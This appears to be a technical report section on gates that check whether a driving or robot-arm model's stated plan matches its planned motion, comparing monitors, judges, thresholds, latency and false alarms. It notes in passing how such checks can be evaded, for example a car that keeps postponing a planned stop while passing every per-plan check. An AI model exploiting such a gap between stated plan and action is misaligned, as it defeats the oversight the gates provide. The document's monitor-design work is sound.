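Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026), in *Lost in Fog*, kept the seed fixed and degraded the camera images instead. They tested Alpamayo-R1 on 1,996 driving scenes, each with four levels of noise, two of fog, darkness and glare. The text changed in 34% of these trials. When it changed, the trajectory differed from the one for the clean image by 21.8 metres on average, compared with 4.1 metres when the text stayed the same. These distances combine the differences at all 64 waypoints, so they correspond to roughly 2.7 and 0.5 metres at a typical waypoint.

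In one case, a plan to keep distance to the vehicle directly ahead became "Keep lane to continue driving since no critical agent needs attention," although the vehicle was still there. A gate that enforced the new plan would let the car close in on it. The wording doesn't reveal the problem, because the model's texts sounded as certain with noisy images as with clean ones.

A car could therefore suspend enforcement and slow down when the text suddenly changes. With the mildest noise, this rule would have caught 79% of the trajectories that shifted by more than 5 metres on the same combined measure, with false alarms in 4% of the others. With the heaviest noise, it would have caught 63%, with false alarms in 27%. A car that stopped at every change would make many unnecessary stops in darkness, where the text changed in 39% of scenes although the average distance from the human driver's path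 grew by only 5 centimetres.

This test also relies on a clean copy of the same image, which a car in fog doesn't have. Priyadershi and Frtunikj suggest comparing the texts from consecutive moments instead. A new random seed is often enough to change the text, so an alarm that reacted to every new word would often go off in good weather too. Using a language model to score similarity of meaning can rate different manoeuvres as similar. On the measure Priyadershi and Frtunikj tried, where 1 means identical, "keep distance to the lead vehicle" and "keep lane since the road is clear" scored above 0.85, so an alarm would have to compare the manoeuvres themselves.

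Good results in clear weather may not carry over to bad weather. Car-following scenes had the lowest trajectory error with clean images but one of the largest increases under heavy noise. In DriveAlignBench, plans to follow a vehicle were among the most reliable. A designer choosing what to enforce for each manoeuvre needs results for each kind of weather the robot will work in.

### Turning words into something a program can check

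Even a reliable plan may specify too little to be enforced. In DriveAlignBench, 40 of the 150 texts contain no decision about speed, so a trajectory at any speed would match them. Designers can make plans stricter by changing their format, but each format has some other drawback.

| Format | Example | What a program can check | What the format loses | What a person can read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
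| Free text | "Nudge left due to the trash bin" | Whatever a judge can infer from the words | Nothing | Everything |
| Fixed labels | nudge left | Whether the motion crosses set thresholds | The reason, the object, the extent | The manoeuvre |
| Executable tokens | prepare right turn, decelerate, yield to hazard | Each token against its own threshold | Which hazard, and where it is | The manoeuvre and the type of reason |
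| Learned codes | 16 16 16 27 16 16 | Whether the code belongs to a known task | The wording of the instruction | Nothing without a lookup table |
| Logical formula | for the next 6.4 s, gap ≥ 10 m | Every quantity the robot can measure or predict | Whatever nobody put into numbers | The symbols, but often not what they allow |

Free text leaves the limits of a manoeuvre to whoever interprets it. Yu and colleagues' annotators accepted a "nudge" of about three metres because the car stayed in its lane, but a language model judge rejected it as too large. The judge also rejected a "stop" because the car was still moving at a few centimetres per second. Many plans also refer to things that the trajectory doesn't contain, such as the position of a crosswalk. A model could also learn to produce vague plans that almost any motion would satisfy.

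Fixed labels remove variation in wording. NVIDIA's Alpamayo 2 Super, released in August 2026 as a larger successor to Alpamayo 1.5, can output labels for speed, steering and lane choice as well as sentences. NVIDIA suggests using the labels to check whether a trajectory agrees with the intention, but they are often wrong. On 94,000 clips, their overlap with the correct labels was 75% for steering, 74% for lane choice and 62% for speed. In NVIDIA's example code, one call to the model produces the sentence and label, and a separate call produces the trajectory, so a designer who copied it would be comparing a trajectory with a label from a different run.

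A label also needs a numerical definition. Mayumu and colleagues count "stop" as fulfilled if the car's speed at the end of the trajectory is below 0.5 metres per second. By this rule, the trajectory matched the text in only 62% of plans to stop. But the rule can reject a good stop. If a car travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second) brakes for a distant red light at a comfortable 2 metres per second squared, it is still moving at 1.1 metres per second when the trajectory ends after 6.4 seconds. A better rule would require the car to slow down fast enough to come to rest before the stop line, so the gate would need the line's position.

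Executable tokens are labels that the model generates instead of sentences and uses as input to compute the trajectory. In *XCoT-VLA* (2026), from the carmaker XPeng, a plan consists of two to six tokens from a fixed vocabulary. The plan for a right turn near a pedestrian might be "prepare right turn", "decelerate" and "yield to hazard". On lane changes, the average sideways error was 0.31 metres, compared with 0.36 for a version that generated long explanations and 0.59 for one that generated no reasoning.

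XPeng estimates that generating the tokens takes at most 66 milliseconds, which is fast enough for a system that plans twelve times per second, while generating 80 tokens of ordinary text takes at least 279 milliseconds. Most of the difference comes from generating fewer tokens. At XPeng's rate of 3.25 milliseconds per token, an ordinary ten-token sentence would also be fast enough.

*XCoT-VLA* did not test whether replacing a token changes the motion to match. The part of the model that computes the trajectory also has access to the camera images, so the word "executable" describes the design but does not prove that the tokens and the motion are strongly coupled. The short format also makes reliability harder to check. "Yield to hazard" does not identify the hazard, so neither a person nor a program can tell what to look for in the images. A token for holding at a red light is easier to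 check, because a camera can confirm that the light is red.

Learned codes are even further from ordinary language. In *CoBoVLA*, Arora, Agarwal and Agrawal (2026) built a controller for a simulated robot arm in which a small language model turns each step of an instruction into a code of six numbers. "Put the bowl on top of the cabinet" becomes 16 16 16 27 16 16. A planner combines this code with the camera images and outputs further codes for short movements, which a third network carries out without access to the instruction. When the instruction said "sideboard" instead of "cabinet", the language model produced the code for putting the bowl on the plate in 32 of 34 cases. Anyone with a lookup table for the six-number codes could have spotted the mistake before the arm moved.

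Arora and colleagues tested 4,092 rephrased instructions for ten tasks. In 417 cases, the numeric code stating the arm's plan matched none of the ten tasks. A gate could easily block those cases, which would prevent about 280 failures but also about 137 successes in which the arm did the right thing despite the invalid code. In another 181 cases, the code was valid but for the wrong task. The arm failed every time, usually by carrying out that other task, and a gate that compared the motion with the code would have allowed this because the two matched.

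### "Keep distance", written as a formula

Logical formulas are the strictest format. Signal temporal logic, which *Video2STL* (2026) uses to specify robot movements, combines conditions on measured quantities with time limits. G[0, 5] means "always during the next five seconds", and F[0, 5] means "at some point during the next five seconds". The logic also assigns each motion a margin, which is positive if the motion satisfies the formula and negative if it does not.

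To enforce "keep distance to the lead vehicle", a designer first needs a distance. German traffic law requires a gap that is generally large enough for a driver to stop even if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. *SanDRA* (2025), a decision-making system for automated cars, turns this into

d = v²/2a − u²/2b + v·t

where v is the car's speed, u is the speed of the vehicle ahead, a and b are their strongest braking rates, and t is the car's reaction time. If both can brake at 8 metres per second squared and the car reacts in half a second, a car at 10 metres per second behind a van at 7 needs a gap of 8.2 metres.

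The obvious formula is G[0, 6.4](gap ≥ d), which requires a safe gap throughout the trajectory. It fails as soon as the van cuts in six metres ahead. The gap is already 2.2 metres too short, so every possible motion violates the formula, and the gate would block even a trajectory that brakes. The rule needs a time limit for restoring the gap. It also needs an exception, since cars moving off in a queue are always close together:

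G[0, 3.4]( vehicle ahead ∧ v > 3 → F[0, 3](gap ≥ d) )

At every moment in the first 3.4 seconds, if a vehicle is ahead and the car is moving faster than 3 metres per second, the car must have a safe gap within the next three seconds. The two periods add up to the 6.4 seconds that the trajectory covers. If the car slows to the van's speed of 7 metres per second within one second, the gap shrinks to 4.5 metres. At equal speeds the car needs only 3.5 metres, so the motion passes with a margin of one metre. If the car holds its speed, it never has a safe gap and hits the van after two seconds, so the gate blocks that motion. A trajectory that touched the van and then dropped back could still pass, so the car also needs a shield against collisions.

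*Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) separates writing a rule in logical form from deciding what its terms mean in measurements, and puts exceptions into the "if" part. Defining the terms involves most of the difficult choices. In the *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023), a version of the same distance rule exempts convoys and applies only above 10 metres per second. It is meant to flag only certain violations, so it is too lenient for a gate. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, a car that planned to keep its distance drove below 10 metres per second for the first four seconds, so the rule would not have applied.

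The words "keep distance" only selected a rule that the designer had written. They supplied none of the numbers in its formula, so the gate enforces the designer's idea of a safe gap. The gate also needs its own measurement of the gap, from independent sensors, and a prediction of how the vehicle ahead will move, because the trajectory contains only the car's own motion. If the sensors detect no vehicle ahead, the gate can treat the plan as ungrounded instead of enforcing it.

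People who have to approve such formulas tend to misjudge them. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people whether formulas in signal temporal logic would guarantee that a team won a simple game of capture the flag. They were right 45% of the time, whereas always answering "yes" would have scored about 50%, because half of the formulas did guarantee a win. Participants usually recognised the formulas that guaranteed a win, but they also approved those that allowed a loss more than half the time. Translating the symbols into English made no significant difference, and people who knew formal logic did only somewhat better. Most participants were beginners with a few minutes of practice, so engineers who work with one rule for months may well do better.

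The worst mistake with a gate is approving a formula that permits harm. A designer should therefore test each formula on recorded motions, including dangerous ones it should block, before relying on anyone's reading of it. The supervisor of the finished robot will probably see only the sentence, not the formula. Someone who reads "keep distance" won't know that the gate allows a short gap for three seconds unless the designer tells them.

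## Checking a motion against the plan before it is carried out

The gate can check a plan such as "Keep distance" with a formula only if someone has written one. Most plans have no formula, so the gate has to compare a sentence with a list of numbers. For example, Alpamayo might state "Change lanes to the left" and output 64 positions and headings relative to the car's current position and heading, with no information about lanes.

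Yu and colleagues divide this translation problem into two parts. A program has to work out which manoeuvre the sentence means, even though a model might describe the same one as "move over" or "merge right". It also has to decide whether the numbers amount to that manoeuvre, which often can't be determined from the numbers alone because, for example, whether a car keeps its lane depends on where the lane goes.

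They count a trajectory as inconsistent if it contradicts the plan, omits part of it, or strays too far from it to perform the planned manoeuvre. For example, a trajectory is inconsistent if the plan was to stop but the car only slows down. They built three monitors to detect these mismatches, each using more information than the one before.

### Matching labels

The simplest monitor converts the sentence and the trajectory into the same fixed set of labels, such as "stop" or "steer left". It labels the sentence using a dictionary of 200 phrases. A separate program divides the trajectory into segments and labels each one according to whether its speed, acceleration and curvature cross set thresholds. The monitor accepts the trajectory if all the sentence's labels appear among the trajectory's labels in the same order.

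Yu and colleagues reconstructed this method from the description in *Alpamayo-R1*, where NVIDIA used it as a training reward. The reward was one point if the text and trajectory matched in both speed and steering, and zero if they didn't match or if the program recognised no driving decision in the text. Giving unrecognised text a zero is harmless in training, but a gate that did the same would block good motions because of an unfamiliar phrase.

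Label matching works much better when the robot states its plan using the same labels as the check. In *Commit2Drive*, Zhang, Shum and Breckon (2026) trained a driving model to choose one of four speed decisions, each with a target value such as the speed to reach. A single rule then classifies any three-second trajectory as a stop if the final speed is below 0.5 metres per second, as slowing or accelerating if the speed changes by more than 1 metre per second, and as keeping speed otherwise. On ten simulated routes, the planned trajectory contradicted the stated decision in only 1.8% of frames. Training contributed to this low figure as well as the format, because the researchers penalised the model for trajectories that the rule would classify differently from the stated decision.

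Their vocabulary covers only speed, which is easier to check against a trajectory than steering. In *DriveMA* (2026), another driving model with a fixed vocabulary, rules assign all four speed labels from the trajectory alone. Some of the ten steering labels also require the camera images, because a car on a bend turns its wheels whether it is keeping its lane or leaving it.

### Giving a judge the coordinates

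Yu and colleagues' second monitor uses a judge instead of the dictionary. The judge receives the sentence and a shortened list of waypoints, one for every 0.8 seconds, each with a position, speed, sideways speed and acceleration. The prompt also includes totals such as path length, an explanation of the coordinate system and a few worked examples. The judge scores the match from 1 (the trajectory contradicts the plan) to 5 (the two clearly agree), and the monitor raises an alarm at 2 or below.

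A language model can cope with varied wording, but it still has to guess the shape of the road. When Yu and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5, a large model from Anthropic, the coordinates of the left nudge around the trash bin, it scored the plan and the motion as inconsistent. That answer was reasonable given only the coordinates, which end well to the right because the road bends that way.

### Adding the lane

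The third monitor keeps the judge and gives it the trajectory's position relative to the lane as well. It starts from a detailed map that stores the centre line of every lane, and links these lines into the routes that the car could take from its current position. For each route j it measures e(k, j), the sideways distance from waypoint k to the centre line, and it selects the route with the smallest

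Σₖ e(k, j)²

which is the route that the trajectory follows most closely. The monitor then describes every waypoint by two numbers, the distance travelled along that route and the offset to the left or right of its centre. Engineers call these Frenet coordinates, and *Path Diffuser* (2025), a system for simulating traffic, uses them because they adapt naturally to curved lanes. A car that follows a bend perfectly has an offset of zero throughout.

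In the trash bin example, the offsets show the car moving left across the centre of its lane. The same judge accepted the trajectory as a left nudge once it had this information.

The method has a weakness at junctions because the monitor picks the route that best fits the trajectory, regardless of the plan. If the plan is to go straight on but the trajectory turns left, the monitor picks the left-turning route, and the offsets look like good lane keeping. The prompt also includes the change in heading along the route, so a careful judge can still detect the turn. A designer who knows the intended route could also add the offset from that route.

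Robot arms have the same problem, since a list of joint angles doesn't show whether the knife ends up in the drawer. The equivalent of a lane offset would be the knife's position relative to the drawer, but computing it requires locating both objects. Another option is to give the judge a predicted image of the outcome.

### How accurate the monitors are

Yu and colleagues tested the monitors on the 100 pairs with reliable plans, 26 of which are mismatches. Besides Opus 5.5, they used three judges: Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model; DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a large open model; and Jev 1.14, a decision model, which returns a probability for each possible answer instead of generating text.

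Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of mismatches that the monitor catches. F1 combines them as

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

and is low if either one is low. With lane positions and Opus 5.5, the monitor raised 25 alarms, of which 21 were correct, so its precision was 21/25 = 0.84. It caught 21 of the 26 mismatches, a recall of 0.81, and its F1 was 0.82.

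| Monitor | Judge | Mismatches caught (of 26) | False alarms (of 74) | Precision | Recall | F1 | Median time per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label matching | none | 9 | 13 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.0021 s |
| Coordinates | Qwen3.5-4B | 22 | 28 | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.58 | 27.2 s |
| Coordinates | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19 | 16 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 2.91 s |
| Coordinates | Opus 5.5 | 18 | 15 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.61 | not timed |
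| Coordinates | Jev 1.14 | 21 | 28 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.093 s |
| Coordinates and lane | Qwen3.5-4B | 23 | 16 | 0.59 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 30.5 s |
| Coordinates and lane | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21 | 7 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 3.75 s |
| Coordinates and lane | Opus 5.5 | 21 | 4 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.82 | not timed |
| Coordinates and lane | Jev 1.14 | 23 | 22 | 0.51 | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.102 s |

As a baseline, an alarm that went off for every pair would have a precision of 0.26 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.41. Label matching has a slightly lower F1. It raises fewer false alarms but misses 17 of the 26 mismatches.

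The judge's input matters more than the choice of judge. The small Qwen model scored higher with lane positions (0.71) than Opus 5.5 did without them (0.61). Most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. Across the four judges, adding lane positions removed false alarms on 21 different pairs. In 16 of those pairs, sideways movement relative to the lane differed by at least a metre from sideways movement in raw coordinates. But the lane-aware prompt also had its own worked examples and scoring guide, so some of the gain may come from those. The ranking of the best judges is also uncertain, since Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek differ by only three false alarms.

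Some of the remaining errors are the overly literal readings of "stop" and "nudge" described earlier. Others occur because the judge has no information about other vehicles. In one pair, the plan was to keep distance to a slow vehicle ahead, and the car's speed rose from 9.3 to 10.2 metres per second. Qwen scored the pair as inconsistent on the grounds that the car was closing the gap, but the annotators had marked it consistent. None of the monitors received the size of the gap, so every judge had to infer it from the car's own speed. For such a plan, a formula that uses the measured gap is a better check than any of the four judges.

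Yu and colleagues did not test fixed labels together with lane positions. If the plan arrives as the label "nudge left", a rule could require the motion to take the car at least 30 centimetres to the left while keeping it in its lane. This rule would need no language model and should run in milliseconds. Its accuracy is unknown, but the poor result for label matching isn't evidence against it, because that monitor had neither reliable labels nor lane information.

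### Ten plans a second

A gate has to finish its check before the motion has gone far. Yu and colleagues compare their monitors with a rate of ten plans per second, which leaves 100 milliseconds for each check. *Alpamayo-R1* reaches that rate on a powerful workstation graphics card, taking 99 milliseconds per plan, including 70 to generate 40 tokens of reasoning. The rate depends heavily on the hardware. Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation*, measured about four seconds per trajectory on a DGX Spark, an NVIDIA desktop computer.

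Label matching is fast enough, taking 2.1 milliseconds on one processor core. The judges that reason in text are far too slow. DeepSeek takes 3.75 seconds when given lane positions. In that time, a car at 50 km/h travels 52 metres and completes more than half of its 6.4-second trajectory. Running 38 copies in parallel would produce a verdict for every plan, but each verdict would still arrive 3.75 seconds after the plan. Qwen takes 30.5 seconds, so its verdict would arrive long after the trajectory had ended.

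Nearly all of the checking time is spent generating text that nobody needs. Jeon and colleagues found that Alpamayo's reasoning is usually 11 to 20 tokens long. DeepSeek generates an average of 691 tokens to check it, mostly hidden reasoning before the score. Even at *Alpamayo-R1*'s speed of 1.75 milliseconds per token, 691 tokens would take 1.2 seconds.

Jev skips this text and answers in about 0.1 seconds, including the round trip to a remote server. One check in twenty takes 0.156 seconds or longer, so a gate using Jev would sometimes need to skip a plan. Jev is also less accurate than Opus 5.5, raising false alarms on 22 of 74 consistent pairs, compared with 4 for Opus. Yu and colleagues ran Opus through a service that doesn't report the time per query, but it generated 391 tokens per check, so it is very unlikely to manage ten checks a second. None of the monitors has shown both the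 accuracy and the speed that a car needs. The judges' timings also exclude looking up the lane and preparing the prompt.

A robot arm has more time than a car to check a motion against its plan. If the arm is standing still with an empty gripper, it can usually wait four seconds for the result before it reaches for a knife. A check that is too slow for a car may therefore work well for an arm, as long as the people and objects around it don't move while it waits.

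### Two thousand false alarms an hour

Four false alarms in 74 sounds like a good result, but a car that checks ten plans a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If every plan were consistent and the rate stayed the same, the car would have

36,000 × 4/74 ≈ 1,950

false alarms an hour, or about one every two seconds. With Jev as the judge there would be 10,700. The figure of 1,950 is itself rough. With only 74 pairs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1.5% to 13%, which corresponds to between 500 and 5,000 an hour.

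False alarms would also come in clusters, because a plan changes little in a tenth of a second and the judge is likely to repeat its mistake. If each mistake lasted a full second, the 1,950 alarms would be 195 separate incidents an hour. That is still more than three a minute, and a car that braked for each one would be undriveable.

A stricter threshold reduces the number. The table shows the effect for Opus 5.5 with lane positions, using counts calculated from the precision and recall that Yu and colleagues report.

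| Scores that raise an alarm | Mismatches caught (of 26) | False alarms (of 74) | False alarms per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 1 | 490 |
| 1 or 2 | 21 | 4 | 1,950 |
| 1 to 3 | 25 | 17 | 8,270 |
| 1 to 4 | 26 | 51 | 24,810 |

The other judges show the same pattern. When only a score of 1 raises an alarm, 77% to 88% of alarms are correct, but the monitor catches just 27% to 42% of mismatches. Yu and colleagues suggest this setting when the response to an alarm is disruptive, such as handing over to a fallback controller. The setting that raises the most alarms suits a less disruptive response, such as saving the plan for an engineer to review. Even the strictest setting produces hundreds of false alarms an hour, so changing the threshold is not enough.

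A designer can also have the monitor wait until a mismatch persists before raising an alarm. Yu and colleagues tested this with Qwen and lane positions on the 92 pairs that had enough planning history. Requiring two mismatches in a row reduced false alarms from 16 to 2, which raised precision from 0.58 to 0.88. It also reduced the number of mismatches caught from 22 to 15 out of 25, which lowered recall from 0.88 to 0.60. F1 barely changed (0.70 to 0.71), but the trade could be well worth making for a gate that acts on every alarm.

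Requiring three in a row removed no further false alarms and missed four more mismatches. Majority votes over three or five plans raised more false alarms and missed more mismatches than a single check. Because a vote also counts earlier plans that the car has already dropped, it can raise an alarm about a plan that the judge has just accepted.

The lower recall may overstate the loss, because the annotators labelled only the latest plan in each series, and a mismatch that lasts for one plan may disappear before the car has carried out much of that plan. But a rate of two false alarms in 67 consistent pairs would still mean about 1,070 false alarms an hour.

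### Why ordinary roads may give different rates

Yu and colleagues chose their scenes for variety, so the benchmark's false-alarm rate could be higher or lower than the rate on a normal drive. A long stretch of straight motorway should be easy to check, but it also involves a lot of car-following, where the judges don't have the distance to the vehicle ahead.

Precision would almost certainly fall in ordinary driving, even if the judge made errors at the same rate. In the benchmark, 26% of trajectories did not match their plans. If that share were 1% in ordinary driving, 100 out of 10,000 plans would be mismatched, and Opus 5.5 would catch 81 of them. It would also raise about 535 false alarms on the other 9,900, so only 13% of its alarms would be correct, compared with 84% in the benchmark.

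The benchmark also made the judges' task easier because annotators had removed the unreliable plans, the simulator supplied the map, and all the plans came from one model. On a real road, if builders had moved a lane since the last survey, the monitor would get wrong offsets and the judge would be unable to detect the error.

Finally, a monitor that compares each stated decision with its planned trajectory doesn't check what the car goes on to do. Zhang and colleagues also found that planned trajectories almost always matched the stated decision, but the car's actual motion over the same period contradicted it in 52.4% of frames. Many of these departures may have been sensible, since a car that plans to keep its speed should still brake if the light turns red a second later. But a car could also plan to stop, postpone the braking in each new plan, and never stop, while still passing every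 check. A gate therefore needs to store earlier plans and compare them with the recorded motion.

### Choosing the evidence, judge, threshold and checking frequency

For each statement the gate is meant to enforce, the designer should first ask what a person would need to know to decide whether a motion fits it. For a nudge, this is the offset from the lane, and for "keep distance" it is the gap. If the robot can't measure that quantity, no judge can make up for the missing measurement, and the gate should not enforce the statement.

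*Language2Drive* (You, Fan and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether driving models follow passengers' instructions, gives useful examples of such criteria. "Park in space B204" requires the whole car to be inside the space, at a valid angle and nearly stationary, for a minimum time. An instruction to hold a certain speed along a stretch of road requires the car to complete the stretch, because otherwise a car that stopped before reaching it would pass. The test also pairs each instruction with a feasible alternative, such as turning left with going straight on, and no motion may satisfy both. A designer can test a gate similarly by giving it a motion that correctly carries out the opposite plan and confirming that it raises an alarm.

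The choice of judge depends on how the plan is worded and how much time is available. Rules are enough if the plan uses fixed labels and the evidence consists of measured quantities. A plan in free text needs a language model or a decision model, and only the decision model is currently fast enough for a moving car. Slower judges can still check a stationary arm or review recorded drives. The designer should time the whole check, including the map lookup, and allow for the slowest cases as well as the median.

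It makes sense to set the threshold by counting false alarms per journey instead of per check. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) does this for monitors that detect failing robot tasks, using conformal prediction. A simple version for plans would record journeys in which every motion fitted its plan, note the worst score in each, and set the threshold so that only a chosen share of journeys, say 1%, contain a worse one. Using the worst score from each journey accounts for the thousands of checks and their tendency to fail together. A limit of 1% needs at least 99 recorded journeys and finer scores than whole numbers from 1 to 5. Jev's probabilities could provide those scores, although Yu and colleagues used only its most probable answer.

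The limit holds only if future journeys resemble the recorded ones. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026), which applies the same method to two-armed robots, warns that worn hardware, drifting sensors or a changed environment can invalidate the limit, so the designer has to repeat the calibration periodically. The limit also doesn't cover how many mismatches the monitor will miss. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) accepts this on the grounds that a system with frequent false alarms is impractical to use. If missing a mismatch would be worse than stopping needlessly, the designer can calibrate for recall instead, as *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) does, but this requires labelled examples of the events the monitor must catch.

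How often the gate should check depends on how far the robot may move before an alarm. If a check takes 0.1 seconds and the gate waits for two mismatches in a row, checking every 0.1 seconds gives an alarm within 0.3 seconds, or about 4 metres at 50 km/h. Checking every half second requires a fifth as many checks, but the alarm may take 1.1 seconds, or 15 metres. Yu and colleagues suggest that checking every plan may be unnecessary because consecutive plans overlap, but they do not determine the right frequency. A gate that skips some plans must not let the car carry them out unchecked. It can keep the car on the last approved trajectory until it approves another, as long as that trajectory remains safe in current traffic.

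Before the gate controls anything, it should run silently on ordinary journeys while engineers review its alarms. If it raises no false alarms in 30 hours of driving, they can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below one per ten hours. Any of the monitors tested so far would probably raise a false alarm within the first minute.

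## Choosing another motion that fits the plan

When a motion raises an alarm, the gate can draw another from the same controller and check that one, rather than always stopping the robot. If the robot can wait, wrongly rejecting a good motion then only uses extra computing time. The method works because controllers such as Alpamayo's action expert start from random noise, so the same images and plan can produce many different motions.

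### How SEAL picks a motion

Wu and colleagues call their version of this method SEAL. Their robot model alternates between text and motion. It lists the steps of the task, the steps it has completed and the step to do now, such as "pick up the soup". It then outputs movements until it generates a marker that switches it back to text. The step to do now is the stated plan, and SEAL enforces it as follows:

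1. The model generates K candidate motions for the same plan, usually ten. Each one lasts until the model is ready to write its next plan, so their lengths differ.
2. A separate copy of the simulator carries out each candidate. Steps 1 and 2 run together, because the model needs new camera images every few movements.
3. When a candidate ends, GPT-4o, a vision-language model from OpenAI, receives the plan, an image from the start of the task and two images of the predicted final state. It answers whether the outcome fulfils the plan.
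4. The robot carries out the first candidate that GPT-4o accepts, and SEAL drops the others.

GPT-4o receives no images of the path between start and finish, so a motion that knocks over a cup on its way to the soup can still pass. Taking the first accepted candidate also favours motions that finish in fewer steps, a preference a designer would not choose for an arm carrying a knife.

### What SEAL achieved

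Wu and colleagues tested SEAL on LIBERO, a collection of simulated household tasks, with 50 trials per task. They compared it with three versions of the same model: one that generates no text, one that generates plans that nothing checks, and one that generates no text but scores short pieces of motion with a value function, a network trained on demonstrations to estimate progress towards the goal. The table shows average success rates after training on the largest of three datasets.

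| Tasks | No text | Value function | Unchecked plans | SEAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 85% | 87% | 89% | 97% |
| Instruction reworded | 73% | 71% | 86% | 95% |
| Objects described differently | 72% | 81% | 81% | 91% |
| Other objects added or swapped | 84% | 83% | 91% | 98% |
| New camera angle and background | 28% | 23% | 25% | 45% |
| New combinations of familiar steps | 16% | 16% | 38% | 53% |

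On familiar tasks, SEAL succeeded 94 to 97% of the time, depending on the training data. The 15-point gain on new combinations appeared only with the largest dataset. With the smallest, SEAL did slightly worse than unchecked plans (16% against 18%). Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to more varied training, which helps the model generate better candidates.

SEAL's gains also varied widely between tasks. For putting the cream cheese and the tomato sauce in the basket, SEAL raised the success rate from 30% to 82%. For the milk and the tomato sauce, the rate rose only from 2% to 4%. Suppose this second task consists of four equally hard plans: pick up the milk, put it in the basket, and the same for the sauce. A 2% success rate would then mean that each plan succeeds 38% of the time. Ten independent attempts at each plan, with a perfect judge choosing among them, would raise the overall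 rate to 96%. The actual rate was 4%, so probably at least one plan almost never produced a good candidate, or GPT-4o kept misjudging it. The only other task with a rate this low under SEAL, also 4%, involved the milk too.

### The simulator as a perfect predictor

Once GPT-4o accepted a candidate, SEAL set all ten copies of the simulator to that candidate's final state and continued from there. The experiments therefore show how well the method works when execution always matches the prediction. On a real arm, Wu and colleagues would use a learned world model (a network that predicts the results of actions) or a detailed digital copy of the scene.

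A poor world model can make the check worthless. *Verify2Act* (2026) describes a system that uses predicted images to check a robot's plans against its goal. With a different world model, the system could not verify 38% of the plans within its limit on attempts and carried them out anyway. The unverified plans succeeded 67% of the time, and the verified ones 59%.

SEAL would also be slower on a real arm than its reported times suggest. With ten candidates it averages 347 milliseconds per step, 184 for generating motions and 163 for checking them, compared with 147 for a single candidate. But these averages are spread over all the steps of a task, and each GPT-4o query takes 7 to 10 seconds. A real arm could not start on a plan until at least one complete candidate had passed, so in a task with four plans it would wait about half a minute in total. A faster judge would shorten this wait.

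### Checking against the plan or the instruction

FOREWARN, an earlier system from some of the same researchers, does run on a real robot arm. Wu, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested it in *From Foresight to Forethought* with a controller that states no plan. FOREWARN draws 100 motions from the controller, sorts them into six groups of similar motions, and uses a learned world model to predict the outcome of each group's average motion. A language model trained on the robot's recordings describes each outcome in a sentence, such as "the robot grasps the cup by the handle", and picks the motion whose outcome best suits the user's task description. The whole process takes 3.7 seconds. Success rose from 30% to 80% for picking up a cup, from 20% to 70% for a bag of chips, and from 10% to 70% for putting a fork in a bowl.

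The language model described 82% of outcomes correctly with the prediction step and 37% without it. Similarly, judges that read raw coordinates struggled to recognise driving manoeuvres. *Verify, Act, Distill* (2026) also found that a checker working from predicted states chose better motions than one working from the motions themselves, although its researchers could not explain why.

*Scaling Verification Can Be More Effective than Scaling Policy Learning* (Kwok, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes CoVer-VLA, which scores motions directly and omits the prediction. A network trained on recorded demonstrations scores how well a motion matches the current image and the user's instruction. A language model rewords the instruction to give eight versions, and the controller proposes five motions for each. The system selects the wording whose motions score best on average, then the best motion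 for that wording. In two tasks on a real arm, this raised the success rate by an average of 45 percentage points over a controller trained on reworded instructions. Scoring 16 candidates adds 8 milliseconds to the 445 needed to generate them.

Neither FOREWARN nor CoVer-VLA makes a stated plan binding. Suppose the user asks for the soup and the cream cheese, and the robot's current plan is "pick up the soup". A motion that picks up the cream cheese fits the instruction but not the plan, so SEAL should reject it, while CoVer-VLA could accept it. If the plan wrongly names the butter, SEAL enforces the mistake, whereas a check against the instruction could catch it. Newer systems also mostly don't check motions against the plan. *DiVeR* (2026) scores candidates against the instruction, and *Learning Low-Latency Action Verification for Frozen Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) ranks them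 by predicted task success. A designer who wants the robot to follow both the user and its own plan needs to check motions against both the instruction and the plan.

It is also unclear what an untrained judge like SEAL's can assess reliably. When Wu, Tian and colleagues gave GPT-4o images of the actual outcomes, it described only 52% of the cup and bag grasps correctly. Such a judge may be able to tell whether the soup is in the basket, but not which part of a bag the gripper is holding. In *Think Twice, Act Once*, Singhi, Bialas and colleagues (2026) found no benefit from an untrained judge that had to assess household actions before their outcomes were visible. After training on artificially generated mistakes, their judge raised average success from 65% to 71% on one set of tasks.

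### What more candidates can and cannot repair

Let q be the share of candidate motions that fit the plan. The judge accepts a fitting motion with probability t and a non-fitting one with probability f. A candidate therefore fits and passes with probability qt, and passes without fitting with probability (1 − q)f. If the candidates are independent, the first accepted motion fits with probability

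qt / (qt + (1 − q)f)

The number of candidates, K, does not appear in this formula. It affects only the chance that the judge accepts anything at all, which is

1 − (1 − s)^K, where s = qt + (1 − q)f.

Iyengar (2026) proves in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* that the overall success rate is the product of these two expressions. With t = 0.9 and f = 0.1, the first accepted motion fits 79% of the time if q is 0.3, but only 32% if q is 0.05. The table shows the effect of increasing K.

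| Share that fits (q) | Candidates (K) | Robot makes a fitting motion | Robot makes a non-fitting motion | Judge accepts nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 27% | 7% | 66% |
| 0.3 | 10 | 78% | 20% | 2% |
| 0.3 | 50 | 79% | 21% | 0% |
| 0.05 | 1 | 5% | 10% | 86% |
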